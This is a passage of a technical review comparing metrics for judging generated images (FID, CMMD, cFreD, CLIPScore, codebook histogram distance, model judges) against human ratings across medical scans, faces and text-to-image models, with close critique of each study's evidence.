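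RadImageNet features were more useful for predicting how well software could analyse generated scans. The same researchers used six methods to convert scans from one type to another, such as from MRI to CT, and measured how accurately a separate network outlined organs or tumours in the results. Excluding one difficult dataset, the average correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.70 with RadImageNet features and −0.34 for FID. An encoder can therefore be good at predicting this accuracy without predicting whether a doctor will find a scan realistic.

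A metric's usefulness can also vary within one kind of image. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) used 16 metrics to select synthetic images for training a skin cancer classifier. Selection by FID gave the best classifier for vascular lesions but did no better than random selection for dermatofibromas, a rare benign growth.

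*HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared Inception-V3 with five encoders trained on microscope images of tissue. Of two generators, PixCell-256 scored slightly better than CytoSyn with Inception-V3, but worse with the other five encoders. The difference was largest with CONCH, a CLIP-style encoder trained on tissue images and captions. Two pathologists also ranked altered copies of real images by similarity to the original. Their rankings correlated at 0.95 with Inception-V3's distances and at 0.96 with those of each of two specialist encoders. But the pathologists didn't judge the two generators, so it isn't known which encoders ranked them correctly.

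### A self-supervised encoder for radiology

Woodland and colleagues thought an encoder trained on scans without labels could be especially useful, but they did not test one. In September 2026, *M3-Score* proposed a metric based on such an encoder. The paper argues that CLIP lacks the anatomical knowledge needed to evaluate scans because it was trained on natural images. The metric instead uses RadioDINO, a small vision transformer trained by self-distillation on RadImageNet. The encoders that had done badly with the liver scans were trained on the same images, but their training method and architecture were different.

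The M3 score has three parts, each computed from a different depth of the network. Fidelity is an MMD between real and generated features, averaged over five Gaussian kernels. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, and memorisation is the share of generated images that are unusually close to a real one. A diffusion model trained on brain MRI had the best fidelity of the generators in the paper but covered only 38 per cent of the real images.

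The main evidence for RadioDINO is a test of how well it separates real brain scans from the generator's output. The researchers measured each image's distance from the average real feature vector. They calculated the probability that a random generated image is further from that average than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability was 0.819 with RadioDINO, 0.582 with CLIP and 0.555 with Inception-V3.

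But the researchers collected no ratings from radiologists, so the paper does not show that its score agrees with their judgement. The researchers describe the real and generated examples as difficult to tell apart by eye, so RadioDINO may be detecting differences that people do not see. Detecting them is useful for finding flaws in a generator, but it is not evidence that the score predicts human judgement.

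The paper's other argument against CLIP is that CMMD gave synthetic chest CT scans a smaller distance from real brain MRI (0.664) than it gave synthetic brain MRI from a weaker generator (0.737). FID and the M3 score both placed the chest scans further away. CMMD's apparent error may come from CLIP's response to tissue brightness, which differed because the weaker generator had learned from a different type of MRI. The test also set the kernel's bandwidth from the data instead of using CMMD's standard value of 10.

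Konz and colleagues give some independent reason to doubt CLIP on scans. They compared an early version of a breast MRI generator with a fully trained one whose images were visibly better. The early version scored better on CMMD (0.30 against 0.33, where lower is better), while the fully trained one scored better on FID and on the distance computed with RadImageNet features. For three other kinds of scan, however, CMMD ranked the generators correctly.

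Two further tests in *M3-Score* used damaged scans. When the researchers added strong noise to a tumour, the M3 score rose 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as when they added it to an equal area of healthy tissue. With Inception-V3 features, the ratio was at most 1.10. This suggests that RadioDINO's features capture something about disease, although its score did not change with weaker noise that the Inception-based distances detected.

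The second test covered the centre of each real scan with a black square. These scans had a fidelity distance of 0.044, better than the 0.073 for the diffusion model's undamaged images. The covered scans scored much worse on FID and CMMD. The paper presents the M3 score's weak response as robustness to artefacts, but it is a defect for predicting how people judge realism, because any radiologist would notice a black square in the middle of a brain.

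Even a study with radiologists may be inconclusive if the generators are good. Experts could have rated the brain scans in *M3-Score*, but their answers might have been mostly guesses. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), experts who tried to identify real neck X-rays among synthetic ones had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.061, barely above chance agreement. Their average realism rating was 3.323 for the real images and between 3.228 and 3.320 for the synthetic ones.

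### Glasses, skin and eyes

Judging faces doesn't require medical experts, so larger tests are easier to run. In *Beyond FID*, presented at Eurographics, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people 720 photographs of faces and 720 faces from a GAN. Each image appeared for 350 milliseconds, and participants had to label it "real" or "fake". The generated faces came from 24 stages of a single training run, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68.

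As FID fell, people on average judged more faces to be real. The odds of a "real" answer were about 27 per cent lower for each additional point of FID. This fits Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' advice that FID is reliable for tracking a single training run. It is also an easy test, because the researchers kept only the training stages at which FID had improved, and a GAN's images usually improve during training.

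Nierula and colleagues then looked at images where FID and the participants disagreed, and identified three kinds of flaw that FID seemed to miss:

- irregular skin texture
- badly drawn glasses
- subtle faults around the eyes

Well-drawn glasses, however, made some faces from high-FID stages look more real. The participants agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.301) and disagreed most about the better images.

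FID may plausibly miss these flaws, since its heatmaps for portraits were brightest outside the face. The comparison does not prove that it does, because Nierula and colleagues gave every image the FID of its whole training stage. A generator with a good overall score can still produce an occasional face with broken glasses. Showing that FID overlooks glasses would require comparing sets of images that differ only in how well the glasses are drawn.

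The study tested no alternative encoder, so it cannot show whether SwAV, CLIP or DINOv2 would have detected the flaws in the glasses or the skin. Its 28,800 answers measure opinion of this GAN's faces far more precisely than the scan study measured opinion of any of its generators, but answers about one GAN cannot show how a metric would rank different designs. The researchers expect the same flaws to affect other GANs trained on similar data, and they leave diffusion models to future work. Their data are public, but 30 images from each stage are too few to compute a reliable Fréchet distance with another encoder.

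## Text-to-image models and human preference votes

A text-to-image model has to produce what a written prompt describes, whereas the generators of faces and scans had no instructions to follow. A distance between two sets of images cannot measure whether the generated images match their prompts.

FID, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD compare the set of generated images with a set of reference images, without checking whether each image matches its prompt. If a model received 1,000 prompts for a dog and 1,000 for a cat, and produced a perfect cat for every dog prompt and vice versa, it would get the same score as a model that got every animal right. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-image version of this example to motivate its metric, cFreD.

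Kang and colleagues had solved the same problem for categories by computing a separate distance for each one. That does not work for prompts, because a typical prompt has only one reference photograph.

### CLIPScore and scores trained on votes

One solution is to compare each image with its own prompt. CLIPScore does this with both of CLIP's networks. If u is the image's vector and v the prompt's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100:

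CLIPScore = 100 × u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A model's CLIPScore is the average over its images. Unlike FD-CLIP and CMMD, CLIPScore needs no reference photographs, and it falls if the model produces cats for dog prompts and dogs for cat prompts.

Unlike a distance between sets of images, CLIPScore doesn't penalize a model that produces the same dog for every dog prompt. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that the score can also reward an image that fits the text but looks flawed. Otani and colleagues (2023) compared FID and CLIPScore with human ratings and found critical limitations in each. Even a perfect check against a prompt's wording would be incomplete, because a prompt can imply facts it doesn't state, for instance about a historical event or a particular product. Lim, Ham and colleagues (2026) argue in *FAGER* that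 metrics that compare images with prompts often miss such facts.

Other researchers train a scorer directly on preference votes. They show people images made from the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, and train a vision-language network to give those images higher scores. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained this way, the latter on about 500,000 images. ImageReward starts from a different network, BLIP. These scorers account for both the prompt and the image's appearance, but their scores reflect the tastes of particular voters judging images from particular models. Koo and colleagues therefore expect the scorers to become outdated unless researchers keep collecting votes.

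### A Fréchet distance for each prompt

cFreD needs no votes for training. For each prompt, it compares the distribution of suitable reference images with the distribution of images the model would generate. It then averages the Fréchet distance between these two distributions over all prompts. Koo and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on image-to-image generation.

One image per prompt is too few to estimate a distribution. The method therefore assumes that image features depend linearly on the features of the prompt, with the same remaining spread for every prompt, and estimates this relation from the whole collection. The result is

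cFreD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr((C_r − C_g) T⁻¹ (C_r − C_g)ᵀ) + Tr(S_r + S_g − 2(S_r^(1/2) S_g S_r^(1/2))^(1/2))

The subscript r stands for the reference images and g for the generated ones. The first term is the squared distance between the mean feature vectors, as in FID. C_r and C_g are matrices that describe how image features vary with text features, and T is the covariance of the text features. The second term is large if image features vary with the prompts differently in the generated images than in the reference images. S_r and S_g are the covariances of the image features that remain after accounting for the prompt.

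In the dog and cat example, let the text feature be 1 for a dog prompt and −1 for a cat prompt, and let the image feature be 1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a picture of a cat. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the correct and swapped images both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But C_r is 1 and C_g is −1, so the second term of cFreD is 2² = 4. The third term is 0 because the prompt fully determines the picture in both sets, so cFreD is 4. For a model that ignores the prompt and picks an animal at random, the second and third terms are both 1, so cFreD is 2.

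Koo and colleagues use DINOv2-G/14 for the images and the text network of OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-B, a CLIP-style model, for the prompts. DINOv2-G/14 is larger than the DINOv2 version Stein and colleagues recommended.

### Agreement with votes on three benchmarks

The first benchmark, HPDv2, has human preferences for nine generators and for COCO photographs of the same subjects. The second, the Parti Prompts Arena, has votes on four models. For the third, Koo and colleagues generated images from 1,000 COCO captions with nine newer models and took the models' Elo ratings from a public leaderboard in March 2025.

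The agreement figures are squared correlations, which run from 0 to 1. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that ranks the models backwards can appear to agree with people. In the table, an asterisk marks values where the metric tended to rank models higher when people liked them less. Brackets show the number of image sets used for each correlation.

| Metric | HPDv2 (10) | Parti-Prompts (4) | COCO captions (9) |
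|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08* |
| FD-DINOv2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.29* |
| CLIPScore | 0.63* | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| CMMD | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.22* |
| cFreD | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| ImageReward | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| HPSv2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

cFreD has the highest value of the five untrained metrics on every benchmark. The final version of the paper, *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Frechet Distance*, claims in its abstract that cFreD also correlates better than metrics trained on human preferences. That is true only on HPDv2, where the lead is small. Koo and colleagues' text gives HPSv2 a correlation of 0.94 there, which matches its rank correlation. cFreD's rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.93.

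cFreD matched HPSv2 on HPDv2, even though HPSv2's training data included images from four of the tested models and votes from the same annotators. But cFreD also had an advantage on this benchmark, which makes its equal result less impressive.

### When the votes choose the reference images

On HPDv2 and Parti-Prompts, Koo and colleagues built the reference set from the image people liked best for each prompt, rather than from photographs. A model that wins many votes therefore supplies many of the reference images, and its distance falls because some of its images are compared with themselves. This improves the agreement with human votes for every distance in the table, including FID, so the results are weak evidence of how any of them would do with ordinary photographs as the reference.

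FID, FD-DINOv2, CMMD, cFreD, ImageReward and HPSv2 all rank the four models on Parti-Prompts in the same order as people did. The reported values vary between 0.54 and 0.83 only because the metrics space the models' scores differently. Four models would be too few for a significant rank correlation in any case.

On HPDv2, cFreD's lead over FID depends on the real photographs. People ranked them second of the ten sets, while FID ranked them seventh and cFreD fourth. Without the photographs, the squared correlation over the nine generators is 0.98 for FID and 0.97 for cFreD, and FID puts one pair of generators in the wrong order while cFreD puts two. FID may have ranked the photographs so low because they differ from the reference set, which is made largely of generated images. cFreD may have ranked them higher because it also uses the prompt, and the photographs fit their captions well.

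(The names in the HPDv2 table may be attached to the wrong rows. GLIDE, an early diffusion model, comes first there but last in the human scores for HPDv3, a later benchmark. This would not affect the correlations over all ten sets. The row labelled as photographs does behave as one would expect of photographs, since people liked them but they are far from the reference set.)

The reversed correlation between CLIPScore and human preference on HPDv2 is also suspicious. CLIPScore values lie between 13 and 16 on HPDv2 but between 30 and 34 on the other two benchmarks, which suggests they were calculated differently. When Jia and colleagues tested CLIPScore on pairs of images from HPDv2, the image people preferred had the higher score in 65.1 per cent of pairs. The reversed correlation is therefore poor evidence that people prefer images that fit their prompts less well.

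### The nine newer models

The test on COCO captions is the fairest of the three, because the reference images are the original photographs and the distance is computed without votes. It is also the hardest for the metrics. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the least popular of the nine models but had the best CMMD. Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranked seventh by votes but first by both FID and FD-DINOv2. FLUX.1-dev, the most popular, ranked fifth by FID, seventh by FD-DINOv2 and eighth by CMMD.

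cFreD ranked FLUX.1-dev fourth and was the only one of the four distances whose ranking ran in the right direction. Koo and colleagues call its correlation strong. Before squaring, it is about 0.57 in size, and with nine models it would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant. FD-DINOv2's correlation is almost as large, at 0.54, but in the wrong direction. Because the leaderboard's voters saw images made from other prompts, some disagreement could come from the prompts.

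The small number of images is a further difficulty. Koo and colleagues had 1,000 images per model on this benchmark, but DINOv2-G/14 gives each image 1,536 features, so both the ordinary and the conditional Fréchet distance depend on covariances estimated from fewer images than features. The problem is worse for FID, which uses 2,048 features.

ImageReward and HPSv2 had higher correlations than cFreD on these models, even though the two scorers were trained on votes about images from mostly older models. The ageing that Koo and colleagues warn about had therefore not yet made the trained scorers worse than cFreD. Their test cannot show whether this still holds for 2026 generators.

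### How much does the encoder contribute?

Koo and colleagues were testing their own metric, and they chose its encoders after trying every combination of 43 image encoders and 43 text encoders on the same benchmarks. In the supplement, also titled *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, the correlations for these combinations on the COCO captions range from about 0 to 0.30. The published value of 0.33 is therefore at the top of the range. Someone who had chosen the encoders in advance might have found no correlation with the votes.

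In these combinations, the image encoder mattered more than the text encoder. Most image encoders did well on HPDv2, but only the DINOv2 family was consistently among the best on the COCO captions. MAE, which had met Stein and colleagues' standard on all four of their datasets, was among the weaker encoders on HPDv2 and Parti-Prompts. MAE's features reflect texture and shape more than subject, so they may be better suited to judging realism than to judging whether the subject fits a prompt.

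Inception-V3 is not always worse than other image encoders when used in cFreD. On Parti-Prompts, the average correlation was 0.76 at Inception-V3's own input size and 0.74 at DINOv2's input size. On the COCO captions, it was 0.03 and 0.18, respectively.

The tables do not include an ordinary Fréchet distance with DINOv2-G/14, so readers cannot tell how much of cFreD's improvement over FD-DINOv2 comes from the prompt and how much from the larger encoder. Koo and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore to the COCO results. It ordered 60 per cent of the pairs of models correctly, compared with 67 per cent for cFreD. With the same weights, it ordered 30 per cent correctly on HPDv2, where chance would give 50. They recommend monitoring cFreD together with CLIPScore, although CLIPScore did not agree with the votes on any of their three benchmarks.

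### Sixty-two kinds of picture

Most of these tests use photographs or images that imitate them. In March 2026, Jia and colleagues introduced VisForm, a benchmark of 210,000 images from 12 generators. It covers 62 visual forms, including watercolours, comics, 3D renderings, medical images and scientific diagrams. At least three experts rated each image on 14 dimensions, such as composition, lighting, texture and the severity of artefacts. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was above 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

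Jia and colleagues report that FID agreed with the experts much less on forms unlike photographs, such as sketches and collages. CLIPScore picked the preferred image in 58.2 per cent of VisForm pairs, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their numerical results for the CLIP- and DINOv2-based distances come from two other benchmarks, AGIQA and HPDv3. AGIQA has six generators, and the part of HPDv3 they used has nine generators and a set of real images.

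The table gives the rank correlations, with signs adjusted so that 1 is perfect agreement. On AGIQA, the printed correlations do not match the scores printed beside them, so the table also gives correlations calculated from those scores. CHD is the distance proposed by Jia and colleagues.

| Metric | AGIQA, as printed | AGIQA, from the scores | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
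| FD-CLIP | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| CMMD | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| CHD | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

On HPDv3, FD-DINOv2 agrees with the human scores better than either CLIP-based distance. FD-CLIP and CMMD both place Stable Diffusion 3 closer to the reference set than real images are, although it ranks seventh of ten in the human scores. Kolors, the best generator by the human scores, ranks seventh or eighth on both CLIP-based metrics.

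Much of the agreement comes from three old generators that do badly on almost every measure. Among the six best generators on HPDv3, the rank correlation is 0.54 for FD-DINOv2, 0.37 for CHD, −0.44 for CMMD, −0.60 for FD-CLIP and −0.61 for FID. None of these correlations is significant with six models, but they give no support for using CLIP-based distances to choose between good generators. The human scores also need some caution, because their range of −7.46 to 11.48 looks more like the output of a scorer fitted to votes than average ratings.

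### One vector per image, or many tokens

Jia and colleagues blame the poor results on the fact that FID, FD-CLIP, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD all reduce each image to a single feature vector. Encoders often produce this vector by averaging a grid of features over all positions in the image, as Inception-V3 does. Swapping two entries in the grid doesn't change the average, so information about where things are can be lost. Jia and colleagues also argue that training for recognition makes features insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people notice.

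The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Each entry in the grid combines information from a large part of the image, so moving an eye to the chin would change the entries and not just their order. Vision transformers such as CLIP's and DINOv2's can also summarise an image without simply averaging the entries.

The proposed alternative starts with a tokeniser, a network that turns an image into a short sequence of symbols from which another network can rebuild it. Jia and colleagues use TiTok, which represents an image of 256 × 256 pixels with 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. CHD, the codebook histogram distance, counts how often each token occurs in the real and the generated images. If h_r and h_g are the two lists of frequencies, the first half of CHD is

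(1/√2) ‖√h_r − √h_g‖

Suppose there are only two tokens, split 50/50 in the real images and 80/20 in the generated ones. The distance is then 0.23. The distance is 0 when the frequencies are equal and 1 when the two sets of images share no tokens. The second half of CHD applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring tokens, and CHD is the average of the two halves.

CHD's rank correlation with human judgement averaged 0.93 across VisForm's generators and 0.87 across visual forms. These are strong results, but Jia and colleagues designed both the metric and the benchmark. Their comparisons also cast doubt on whether spatial structure explains the results. On VisForm, the error in predicting human scores was 0.032 with single-token counts, which ignore position, and 0.024 with pairs included. Two tokenisers that keep the tokens in a grid had much larger errors, 0.147 and 0.139. CHD's advantage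 seems to come mostly from what TiTok's tokens represent.

Jia and colleagues' second metric, CMMS, scores single images without a reference set or a prompt. They trained it on ImageNet photographs in which they had replaced a share p of the tokens, with a target score of exp(−20p). The target is 1 for an intact image and 0.37 for one with 5 per cent of its tokens replaced. They also swapped fragments between images and added blur, noise and other distortions. The training used no human labels, but they chose the constant 20 by comparing results with human ratings.

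CMMS, which does not use the prompt, picked the preferred image in 66.7 per cent of VisForm pairs. It did so more often than CLIPScore, which measures only how well an image fits its prompt, or any of the six other scorers tested. The comparison did not include HPSv2 or ImageReward.

### What people weigh when they vote

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) helps explain this result. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open models, both overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present.

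The overall judgement correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, and especially strongly with aesthetics. Votes for the better image therefore mostly reflect how it looks, which limits how much a metric can gain from using the prompt. A metric that agrees with votes may still be poor at detecting missing objects.

People may still care about the objects despite the weak correlation. If both models draw the requested dog, its presence cannot decide the vote, but a model that swapped dogs and cats would surely lose. Raters who find an image attractive may also judge its other qualities more kindly, which would inflate the other correlations. Only one person judged each pair, but the resulting Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with those from a much larger public arena. College students who judged part of the set largely agreed with the researchers.

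Asking raters separate questions is one way to keep appearance from dominating their answers. *Structured Human Assessment of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Corneanu, 2025) reports that raters agreed more when the assessment was built around image quality and fit to the text than in a baseline human assessment.

### Multimodal models as judges

A multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, can also judge images by answering questions about them. A simple example is VQAScore, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Towards a Better T2V Evaluation Metric with VQAScore and GenAIBench* describes as the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Other models compare two images and pick the better one.

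Parthasarathy and colleagues tested several model judges and scorers trained on human votes on their image pairs. Correlation with people's overall judgements was 0.50 for PickScore, 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.40 for both HPSv2 and ImageReward, and 0.36 for VQAScore. They describe this as good alignment, but exact agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.18.

Models and people also reached similar overall verdicts for different reasons. Claude's overall judgement depended heavily on whether the requested objects were present, which mattered little to people. Both Claude and GPT-4o agreed with people most about the objects and less about aesthetics and style.

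The models failed most clearly at judging anatomy. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways, and asked a human evaluator, GPT-4o and Claude whether each body was anatomically correct. The human was right 78.2 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 51.6 per cent and Claude 52.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models often rejected energetic but possible poses, such as running or kicking a ball. A smaller model trained for the task reached only 57.6 per cent.

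The general-purpose judges in this study date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The method remains useful for testing newer judges because it can reveal when one agrees with human verdicts but fails to detect flaws such as a broken arm.

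## Why the distance to reference photographs can grow as images improve

On the COCO captions, FID, FD-DINOv2 and CMMD all tended to give better scores to the text-to-image models that people liked less. Those models differed in many ways at once, so the cause is hard to identify. A similar reversal appears within a single model, where it is easier to study. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses more sampling steps or follows the prompt more strongly, its images score better on ImageReward but worse on FID.

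### Two settings of one model

Dividing the removal of noise into more steps reduces the numerical error in the finished picture. Guidance controls how strongly the prompt affects each step. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u), and combines the two predictions:

ε = ε_u + ω(ε_c − ε_u)

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes.

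*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) measured both effects on 30,000 COCO captions. The table shows some of the results. A higher ImageReward is better.

| Guidance ω | Steps | FID | CMMD | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 8.44 | 0.567 | −0.29 |
| 3.5 | 50 | 9.14 | 0.542 | −0.09 |
| 5.5 | 50 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 0.07 |
| 7.5 | 50 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 0.15 |
| 8.5 | 50 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 0.17 |
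| 7.5 | 35 | 13.34 | 0.572 | 0.13 |
| 7.5 | 20 | 13.37 | 0.562 | 0.10 |

FID was best at the weakest guidance, where the example images had poor detail or did not fully match their prompts. The number of steps had a much smaller effect. CMMD also got worse with more steps, and with guidance above 3.5, so using CLIP features did not prevent the distance from growing as images improved. Since CMMD mostly compares averages, the average CLIP vector of the generated images must have moved away from that of the photographs.

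ImageReward was trained on earlier human votes, so its rise is not a new measurement of human preference. It is especially weak evidence for the guidance results, because *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that ImageReward and HPSv2 scores for SDXL keep rising with stronger guidance even when the images become oversaturated and develop artefacts. The paper suggests that people's votes favour vivid colours, which strong guidance produces. This bias should matter less in the comparison of 20 and 50 steps, because guidance stayed at 7.5, but no raters compared those images.

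Human raters have preferred models with worse FID. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which introduced the PickScore metric, reports a correlation of −0.90 between FID and human raters on COCO captions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper suggests that stronger guidance makes images more vivid, which people usually like, but less similar to COCO photographs. *SDXL* (2023) reports that people clearly preferred SDXL to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, although SDXL had the worst FID of the three on COCO.

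### The Fréchet distance as a cost of moving

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, October 2026) offers a way to identify which differences between real and generated images make FID rise. It interprets the Fréchet distance in terms of optimal transport. If the points of the Gaussian fitted to the real features are moved to form the Gaussian fitted to the generated features, the Fréchet distance is the smallest possible average of the squared distances moved.

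The cheapest plan moves a point x to

T(x) = μ_g + A(x − μ_r), where A = Σ_r^(−1/2) (Σ_r^(1/2) Σ_g Σ_r^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_r^(−1/2)

The subscripts r and g refer to the real and generated images, μ is a mean and Σ is a covariance. With one feature, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. In the earlier example with a distance of 2, the mean went from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, so T(x) = 1 + 2x. Each point x moves by 1 + x, and the average of (1 + x)² is 2, the same as the distance.

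With many features, each move also has a direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions. Lee and Kim define the directional Fréchet distance along a direction w of length one as

FD(w) = E[(w·(x − T(x)))²]

where E is the average over the real Gaussian. The contributions from a complete set of perpendicular directions add up exactly to the Fréchet distance.

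Suppose two features have the same covariance in both sets, and the generated mean is 3 higher on the first feature and 1 higher on the second. The distance is 3² + 1² = 10, of which the first feature contributes 9 and the second 1. A direction along the shift between the means contributes all 10. Lee and Kim first choose the direction with the largest contribution, then the one with the largest contribution among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

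A directional distance can be larger than the Fréchet distance between the two sets' values along that direction. The sets can have the same mean and spread along each feature and differ only in the correlations between features, but transforming one Gaussian into the other still requires movement along those features.

### Simple and cluttered pictures

Lee and Kim generated one image for each of the 30,000 COCO captions, using 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The FID was 14.6. The first of the 2,048 directions contributed 24.0 per cent of the FID, or about 3.5 points, far more than the next two, which contributed 3.8 and 2.5 per cent.

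A direction in Inception-V3's feature space has no obvious meaning, so Lee and Kim used CLIP to describe the main directions in words. They wrote opposing sets of prompts for 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject versus a cluttered scene, and used CLIP to rank the COCO photographs from one extreme to the other for each concept. They defined each concept's direction as the difference between the average Inception-V3 features of the top and bottom tenths of the ranking. They then approximated each main direction as a weighted sum of a few concept directions.

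Simplicity of composition had the largest weight in the first direction, at 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12. On average, the generated images were 0.69 standard deviations further towards the simple end than the photographs. If both sets followed bell curves with equal spread, a random generated image would be further towards that end than a random photograph 69 per cent of the time. This may be because photographs of real kitchens and streets contain many objects that their captions leave out, though the study did not test this.

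A difference in averages accounts for 85 per cent of the first direction's contribution. A viewer may reasonably prefer a clear picture of one subject, but a set of such pictures still differs from COCO. FID can therefore accurately measure the difference between the sets and still be a poor guide to the quality of single images.

The name "composition simplicity" is only approximate. The combined concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the first direction, so they account for about 55 per cent of its squared length. Lee and Kim found that the simplicity concept on its own contributed 10.9 per cent of FID, less than half as much as the direction named after it.

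### What changes with more steps

Lee and Kim then generated eight sets of images, using from 15 to 50 steps, and tracked the same directions across them. The first direction accounted for 66 per cent of the increase in FID, the second for 3 per cent and the third for 2 per cent. The shift towards simpler pictures grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. The simplicity concept alone accounted for 39 per cent of the increase, which is a more cautious estimate of the share explained by composition.

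These percentages are shares of the net increase in FID. The contributions of the first 440 or so directions rose by a total of 1.62 times the net increase, while those of the remaining 1,600 fell by 0.62 times. In those later directions, more steps slightly reduced the spread of the generated features and brought them closer to the photographs. FID still rose because the difference in the earlier directions grew by more.

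### Does DINOv2 remove the problem?

Lee and Kim repeated the 50-step comparison with DINOv2 features. The main concept in the leading direction was again simplicity of composition, and this direction contributed 14.0 per cent of the distance. The generated images were shifted 2.2 standard deviations along it, so a random generated image would be further towards the simple end than a random photograph about 94 per cent of the time.

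This suggests that the distance remains sensitive to composition when only the encoder changes. But the shift of 2.2 cannot be attributed to simplicity alone. The named concepts have a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with this direction, so they account for about 17 per cent of its squared length. The rest could reflect other differences between photographs and generated images, including flaws that people would notice.

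The sweep over steps was analysed only in Inception-V3's feature space, so it is unknown whether FD-DINOv2 rises on COCO at all, or whether the DINOv2 direction also explains a change in FD-DINOv2 as steps increase. Lee and Kim used CLIP to name directions but did not decompose a distance between CLIP features. The CMMD results in *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* show that one CLIP-based score also rises, but not which differences cause the rise.

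### The choice of reference set

More steps do not always worsen FID. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, May 2026) ran the same sweep with six reference sets, using prompts suited to each. It described each set by its density and effective rank. Density is the average of −log d, where d is an image's distance from its 80th-nearest neighbour, so a higher value means a more tightly packed set. Effective rank estimates how many directions the features spread over.

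| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ portraits | −2.36 | 1,220 | Falls |
| FFHQ portraits | −2.48 | 1,243 | Falls |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | −2.74 | 1,341 | Nearly flat |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | Rises |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | Rises |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | Rises |

In a statistical model of the six reference sets, density explained 71 per cent of the variation in how FID changed with steps, and effective rank explained 66 per cent. With FD-DINOv2, the trend still differed significantly between reference sets; density explained 83 per cent of the variation and effective rank 84 per cent. Lee and Pak did not test CLIP features.

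These percentages are less convincing than they appear, because the measures mainly separate the two sets of portraits from everything else. MJHQ-30K and Flickr30K have the same effective rank but different trends, and COCO is denser than MJHQ-30K although its FID rises. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may also be better at some subjects than others. Their simplified mathematical model predicts that the size of FID's response depends on effective rank, but it cannot explain why the response changes sign.

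In their directional analysis, Lee and Kim found that more steps moved the average generated features in a similar direction for all six sets, even though the prompts differed (cosine similarities between the movements were 0.52 to 0.88). Along each set's leading direction, the features moved away from the average of the COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet photographs, but towards the average of the portraits. For MJHQ-30K, a growing difference in the leading directions almost cancelled the improvement in the other directions.

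Lee and Pak also compared FID with precision and recall over the sweep. FID followed precision more closely for portraits and recall more closely for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. So on varied photographs, losing coverage could raise FID more than better fidelity lowers it. But with only eight settings per set, any two quantities that change steadily with the number of steps will be strongly correlated.

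They advise using FID with concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting the reference set's density and effective rank alongside it. The first suggestion is doubtful because Stein and colleagues found that FID's ranking of nine face generators agreed poorly with human judgement. Even if FID improves with more steps on portraits, it can still be a poor way to choose between models.

A model's distance to the reference set can also depend on its training data. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026) argues that models trained on photographs and captions similar to COCO's get a better FID on COCO, even if they were not trained on COCO itself. The paper's own model was trained partly on stylised artwork, which the paper says probably raised its FID. This is plausible, but the explanation favours the paper's own model, and the paper does not test it by changing the training data.

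### Too little variety or too much

The generated images differed from the photographs in variance as well as in average. Along the second direction in the COCO case, which mixes brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs, so they covered a narrower range of these conditions. Along the third, they had 1.16 times the variance. CLIP's concepts did not describe this direction well, but ImageNet's categories linked it to food, so the generated images varied more in their food-related content.

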